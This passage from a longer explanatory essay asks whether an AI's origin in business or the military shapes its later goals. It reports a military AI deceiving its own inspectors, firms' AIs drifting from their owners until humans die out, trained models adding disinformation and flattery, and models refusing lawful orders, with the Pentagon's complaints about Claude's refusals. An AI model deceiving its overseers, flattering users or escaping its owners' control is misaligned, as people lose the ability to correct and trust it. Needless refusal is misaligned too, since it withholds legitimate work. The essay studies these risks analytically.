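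Military means could then replace the AI's original goal. An AI that has become better at violence than at negotiation will tend to use violence to solve problems, and it can always find another possible enemy to prepare for. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with the Soviet Union, which promised to improve workers' lives but spent enormous sums on weapons.

If they are right, a militaristic AI could have started in furniture sales, so its militarism would be little evidence of its origin. But the argument applies only to an AI whose goal has no limits. Defeating a government wouldn't help a car that only has to reach the airport. Force must also serve the AI's goal better than trade, a condition made explicit in a formal model they cite. For a firm with many customers, it usually doesn't.

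Another assumption is that the AI would improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its improved successors. Turchin and Denkenberger see the same danger, since a parent AI might be unable to switch off a smarter copy. They conclude that the AI would work on controlling its successors, whereas Salib thinks it might not create them.

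### Armed forces as customers

Turchin and Denkenberger observed that companies and universities were leading the race to build AI. They thought armies seldom funded fundamental research but could quickly adopt a promising technology once it existed. This is close to what has happened. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had received a contract with the same limit in June, and Google and xAI received theirs in July. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform now includes versions of OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models.

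Military use of AI has gone beyond paperwork. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. If that is true, a model trained as a general assistant was useful in a raid without having been developed from weapons software.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and it refused on 26 February. He declared Claude a supply-chain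 risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the courts have split over them. In August, a California judge found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Based on three earlier cases, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

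On 20 November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic's products were "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which are broader limits than the two bans in the court's opinion. Battle management was also one of the three systems DARPA promised in 1983.

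### Who decides what the model will do?

Anthropic could limit the Pentagon's use of Claude by contract or by training. A contract restricts the customer but doesn't change the model, so if an officer ignored a contractual ban on surveillance, Claude might still do the work. A refusal learned in training is stored in the model's weights, so it remains even if the contract permits the work.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon that an operation under consideration would break the company's terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The majority found this fear reasonable and decided that the law didn't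 require hostile intent by Anthropic, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

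The developer decided what Claude would refuse, and changed it when a customer complained. The Pentagon couldn't change Claude's aims itself, but it could complain, threaten and buy from someone else. It could also avoid negotiating by fine-tuning a model with publicly available weights, which would make it the developer for that last stage of training.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how commercial models make military decisions in simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model surrendered.

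These models had been trained to be helpful assistants and still escalated, which is evidence against the hope that a civilian origin would make an AI peaceful. But the rules of the game had a large effect. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Its weights were the same in both, so an escalation rate depends on the game as well as the model and isn't a direct measure of the model's general tendency to escalate.

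As in the vending-machine tests, the models may also have responded as if the situation were unreal. A model trained on many thrillers and strategy manuals may predict that a story about a nuclear crisis will include the use of a nuclear weapon. A more informative experiment would put a model through the same crisis before and after military training, with the same options and deadline.

### What a military AI would aim at

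Armies want obedience, loyalty and victory, and an AI could learn any of these without the others.

Obedience is the easiest trait to train into a military AI, because a trainer can check whether the system carried out an order. An obedient AI would have few plans of its own, like a self-driving car that waits for an address. Its conduct would depend on who gave it orders, and anyone who stole the password could do so.

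A loyal AI would refuse to obey the thief. It would also need some idea of who or what counts as its side, and training might leave that vague. In peacetime exercises, loyalty to a general, an elected president or the constitution would nearly always lead to the same actions, so an AI could learn any of the three and look the same to its trainers. The difference would appear during a coup, when those loyalties conflict. Turchin and Denkenberger raise a worse case, in which two AIs each aim to destroy the other's side, so that their combined goals amount to killing everyone even though neither AI has that goal.

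Victory is a convenient training goal because a simulated battle has a clear winner and a program can fight millions of them. It is also the goal most likely to cause trouble after a war. A system trained to beat opponents can meet its goal only while it has opponents, and a score based on winning gives no credit for a settlement that makes a battle unnecessary. Designers could reward low casualties and early ceasefires, but they would have to put a number on how many lost battles a saved village is worth.

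### What it would understand

A military AI should become very good at working out what an opponent knows, wants and expects. It would have to recognise a feint, judge whether a threat is serious and hide its own plans. Other AIs might learn to deceive people by accident, but the army would teach this one to do it on purpose and would count misleading an enemy as a success.

An AI trained to deceive the enemy might also deceive its own side. The insecure-code experiments give some reason for hope, since a model that wrote unsafe code for a legitimate class did not become malicious elsewhere. An AI that learned deception as a lawful part of war might similarly remain honest with its commanders. But trained behaviour can return when a situation resembles the training, and an inspector who arrives unannounced, asks probing questions and can shut the system down might look rather like an opponent.

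A military AI would probably have a limited understanding of war itself. Major wars are rare and enemies keep their records secret, so most of its training would have to take place in simulations. A simulation can include only what its designers have thought of, and Turchin and Denkenberger point out that many wars were won by breaking the previous rules of war.

An AI trained mainly on battles would also understand peace poorly. It might predict where villagers could hide a missile launcher but have no idea why they resent the soldiers who search for it. A commercial model adapted for an army would have learned a lot about resentment, though its new training might give it little reason to use that knowledge.

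### Orders it should refuse

Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse orders that are clearly criminal, so an army that wants its AI to follow the law can't want it to obey every order. But even a good system for refusing would be frustrating to use.

Suppose an AI receives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. It correctly refuses 95% of the unlawful orders and mistakenly refuses 1% of the lawful ones:

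unlawful orders refused: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

lawful orders refused: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About 91% of its refusals would be mistakes. Officers would reasonably come to regard refusals as faults, and some of those faults could get people killed. Cutting the rate of mistaken refusals to 0.1% would leave about 10 of them, so roughly half of all refusals would be right. That requires an AI that understands the law and the situation much better. Training it to refuse less is far easier, but removes correct refusals along with mistaken ones. A contract that asked for "minimal refusal rates", like the Pentagon's draft, would not distinguish between correct and mistaken refusals.

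Human armies can tolerate some disobedience because soldiers differ. If an officer orders a hundred soldiers to commit a massacre, a few may refuse, and sometimes that is enough to stop it. A hundred copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse.

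## Would competition push every kind of AI toward the same goals?

A company managed by AI still has competitors, and so does an army whose drones fly themselves. If some aims make an AI slower or more expensive to use, the organisations that use it may lose to rivals. After enough rounds of this competition, the surviving AIs might all behave alike, whether they started in scheduling, driving or air defence.

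### Two routes to one ending

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) makes this argument through several versions of a story called "The Production Web". In the first, researchers publish a new method that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build management-assistant software, which analyzes a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry, replacing even some chief executives, and firms that keep slower human decision-making fall behind.

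The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities form a network with robotic factories that can make almost anything, and the network needs nothing from outside. One company develops an engineering assistant that can also improve the management software. Within a few years, machines replace almost all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Banks are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to follow what is happening.

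At first, people have little reason to complain, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The low prices also make it hard to prove harm in court. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until no people are left.

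The second version begins with engineering:

| | Management first | Engineering first |
|---|---|---|
| First product | An assistant that recommends business decisions | An assistant that writes code from engineers' instructions |
| First jobs to go | Managers, sometimes chief executives | Engineers, sometimes chief technology officers |
| Later product | An engineering assistant that also upgrades the management software | A management assistant that decides what to build and instructs the coding software |
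| Ending | Human extinction | Human extinction |

Since 2021, AI has taken over programming faster than management, which looks more like the second version. In a third version, the banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, stricter countries fall behind or relax theirs too, and the story ends the same way.

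### The same outcome, but the same goals?

Critch calls the pattern behind these stories a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the result doesn't depend on who does which step: different people can lead at different points and the group still ends up in the same place. In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. When one firm keeps its human managers, its rivals overtake it, and when banks stay slow, companies find another way to pay.

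Correcting one AI or closing one company might achieve very little while the others remain under competitive pressure. Similarly, it may be easier to persuade a whole group to skip a restaurant than to keep one person away when the rest are going.

Critch also applies the idea to war, imagining two countries that each build an AI system to watch for attacks and promise total retaliation. A malfunction then starts a war that kills everyone. In one version, the machines retaliate automatically, and in another, people retaliate based on false information from a machine. The outcome is the same whether or not humans make the decision, because both versions depend on the policy of answering one major threat with another.

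However, these stories describe the same outcome for humans, which is a weaker claim than the same goals for AI. Critch writes that each firm in the Production Web is only loosely "maximizing production". The firms' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training tuned for productive business practices when management assistants were new. Competition explains why the firms produce so quickly, but that early training determines their software's goals.

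Suppose one firm's software learned to keep warehouses full and another's learned to close deals. While they compete, both have to make and sell things efficiently, so they look much the same. If their rivals disappeared, the first might keep building warehouses, and the second might set up new companies to make deals with. The furniture program's two possible aims also couldn't be told apart while they led to the same choices.

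Engineering-first software might similarly keep a preference for code that passes its tests. This difference in preferences hardly matters in the Production Web scenario, because everyone dies either way, but it would matter a good deal to people if they survived.

### Where would the owners lose?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences, objected in the comments on the post. He argued that an AI that really served its owners could automate a firm just as fully and produce just as efficiently. He asked when such an AI would start using the firm's resources against its owners. If oxygen were running out, it should work as hard to secure it for them as other AIs worked to secure electricity for their factories. Competition makes firms produce and reinvest, but people could still decide what to do with the proceeds.

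Christiano also thought that preserving human values would cost very little. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times as large, her share of it will be

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.69

of what it was. Christiano's own rough estimate was that she would lose about half. Even so, she would be thousands of times richer than when she started.

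Critch replied that alignment, meaning how well an AI does what people want, comes in degrees, and that small shortfalls compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly and accepts corrections. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage without them, even though the AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but the boards fail to agree to do so.

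Christiano answered that it is a standard case of misalignment when an AI pleases its board from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants. Better training should fix that, and a properly aligned AI wouldn't need such frequent meetings.

Much of this disagreement arises because Christiano's calculation is about how an owner spends her profit, while Critch is worried about expenses that raise the cost of each product. Suppose the furniture firm sells a table for £100 that costs £97 to make and deliver. If the owner spends her £3 profit on opera tickets rather than new machinery, the firm grows more slowly but survives. If checking the AI adds £5 to the cost of each table and rivals don't check theirs, the firm loses £2 on every sale and eventually closes.

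Christiano's reply therefore works if training can make an AI reliable enough to need very little checking. Critch's story is more plausible if the AI is trained on a stand-in for what its owners want, such as recorded profit, because someone has to keep comparing the stand-in with what they actually want. Neither Christiano nor Critch estimated what the checks would cost.

A law requiring every firm to check its AI would remove the disadvantage, since all tables would cost about £5 more. Another commenter thought the United States, China and a few other powers could enforce such rules, and would want to for the same reason they have avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident. His personal estimates, which no calculation supports, were at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep loosening their control over AI this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3%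 chance of a takeover by a single power.

### An economy without customers

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, had earlier described an "ascended economy", in which business drifts out of human control. His essay *Ascended Economy?* starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families and its chief executive wants a yacht. At the end of the supply chain, a mother wants to drive her child to soccer practice.

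The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the company, which now makes batteries for lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. The economy grows quickly, but nobody wants what it produces. In this account, much of a company's concern for people comes from the people in it, so automation removes that concern whether the software began in accounting or in robotics.

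Alexander also gives a good argument against his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones had to sell to those companies, and people owned the first shares. A purposeless loop would therefore have to form by accident. For example, a steel company might trade steel for mining robots with a robot company that uses the steel to build more of them. The two could expand forever without anyone else wanting either product.

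Alexander also thought that the original purpose could weaken along a supply chain. Perhaps a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer departs slightly from what the next one wants. If each layer lost 1% of the original purpose, a little over a third would remain (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), assuming that errors never cancel out and nobody corrects them. But he doubted that things would go this way, because he expected superintelligence to arrive suddenly in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

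*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the institutions also serve people because they can't work without them. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so most companies need customers who earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to do so.

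None of this requires an AI with a bad goal. A ruler with an army of perfectly obedient AIs would no longer need the goodwill of human soldiers, even if the AIs wanted nothing for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Christiano's owner, who would have a vast fortune and 69% of her former share, would experience only mild relative disempowerment.

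*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped halfway, companies and governments would still need people for some work, and those people would keep some bargaining power.

### Do buyers choose friendly AI?

One commenter in *AI origin question* hoped that the market would select friendly assistants, and argued that a laboratory building AGI in isolation would throw away the progress companies had already made. A critic replied that buyers choose friendly-*looking* assistants. The critic's examples included unaffordable mortgages, a carmaker that leaves a dangerous defect in place because lawsuits would cost less than repairs, and a wine containing poisonous chemicals that taste nice.

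Another reply in the thread defended the market. It argued that software of the time had no hidden intentions, because sellers had decided what it would do. People buy an assistant to act on their behalf, so a company could win customers by offering one that didn't secretly work for the seller. Governments could regulate the rest.

Both sides are describing real markets. Which of them is right depends on whether the buyer can see the harm and whether the buyer suffers it:

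| | The buyer can see the harm | The buyer can't see the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer suffers it | An assistant books the wrong flights | An assistant recommends insurance because its maker earns a commission |
| Other people suffer it | A sales program lies to a shop's customers | A pricing program secretly fixes prices with rivals' programs |

Customers will soon abandon an assistant that books the wrong flights, as one hopeful commenter expected. Independent tests could help when an assistant recommends insurance to earn a commission, because buyers would avoid it if they knew about the commission. But a shop owner may know that her sales program lies and keep it anyway because it brings in money. A court, customers who feel cheated, or someone else would then have to stop it.

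Flattery is a harder version of the insurance problem because the buyer enjoys it. If an assistant calls a weak business plan brilliant, the person who wrote it may rate the answer highly and not discover the mistake until she has spent her savings. If the assistant is then trained on her rating, it becomes more likely to give similar praise. A rating collected a year later could have the opposite effect, but a company that wants to improve its assistant this month can't wait for it. Companies that compete for immediate approval could all end up with flattering assistants, even if their models began quite differently.

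Competition could also preserve the differences between kinds of software. Crashes harm a driverless car's passengers and are obvious to them, so carmakers have a strong reason to compete on safety. An army buys weapons partly to harm enemies, and may choose the supplier whose weapons do this best. Because an AI's customers are part of its origin, a business AI and a military AI could become less alike even if both face fierce competition.

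### Training for sales, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when models are trained to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories.

Another language model played 20 audience members with different biographies. They compared two versions of each message, commented on them and chose one. In the simpler method, the researchers trained the message-writing model to produce the version most of the audience preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to remain truthful.

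GPT-4o then looked for faults in messages about products, candidates and stories that the models hadn't seen in training. These are the percentages of messages with each fault, before and after the second method:

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
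| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, another changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

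The headline figures make the effect sound larger than it was. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. For Llama, that 14% is the change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures also appear to come from copies of Llama trained by different methods. The rate of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, which is much harder to dismiss.

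The two models clearly became more alike only in disinformation on social media, where the gap between them fell from about 6 percentage points to less than 1. The gap in product misrepresentation hardly changed, and the gap in populist rhetoric grew from 3.7 points to 4.9. Competition mostly moved both models in the same direction, but their starting points still mattered. However, the training was short, and the experiment measured what the models wrote rather than their goals.

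The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They saw only the descriptions, so they couldn't check whether a watch case was really silicone. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real users might reduce the problem, because real users know things about the world and can penalise invented facts. That seems more likely to work for false claims about a watch case, which the customer eventually handles, than for false claims about a distant bombing.

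Developers can refuse to take part in some of this competition. When the researchers tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media. GPT-6 Astra's results on Vending-Bench also showed that success doesn't always require deception.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a more general reason to expect AIs to converge on similar goals. He argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, which could include AIs. Because selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic toward others, he expects the most successful AIs to pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

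"Selfish" here describes an effect rather than a feeling. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, uses the word for traits that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. One example is an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand. Its users get the help they wanted, but people lose some control over AIs' internal workings.

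Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because that shape works well for fast swimming. Business and military AIs might come to resemble each other for a similar reason. But dolphins still have to surface to breathe, because they kept the lungs of their land-dwelling ancestors. Selection could likewise make AIs similarly good at winning customers or contracts while leaving their other inherited aims in place, as long as those aims don't put them at much of a disadvantage.

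In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's argument as it stands. They point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and becomes less so when someone directs it. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry prefers to compare AIs with domestic animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers could similarly select AIs for helpfulness, even in a highly competitive race. Boudry explains in *The Selfish Machine*, a post about the joint paper, that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is.

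In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes a later paper by three biologists and AI scholars who warn of "Evolvable AI" and dispute his and Friederich's conclusions. He submitted a reply. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he also criticises the related argument that intelligent systems with almost any goal would seek power. He says this argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

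The comparison with dogs also came up in *AI origin question*, where one commenter called them "our first AI". Another recalled reading that dogs are less intelligent than wolves but better at understanding human cues. Dogs would be a reassuring precedent if AI developers were willing to give up some intelligence for friendliness, but companies are competing to sell more intelligent systems.

Breeders also select for traits they can see. They bred dogs for flat faces, and many of those dogs struggle to breathe. Similarly, a developer who selects AIs for helpful behaviour in tests could end up with some that are helpful mainly in tests, and a buyer can choose an assistant that only looks friendly.

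Moreover, dogs don't design the next generation of dogs, whereas AI already writes much of its developers' code. People still direct that work and decide which models to release. If companies handed those decisions to AI to save time, AIs would be choosing which of their successors to keep, and the comparison with dog breeding would no longer hold.
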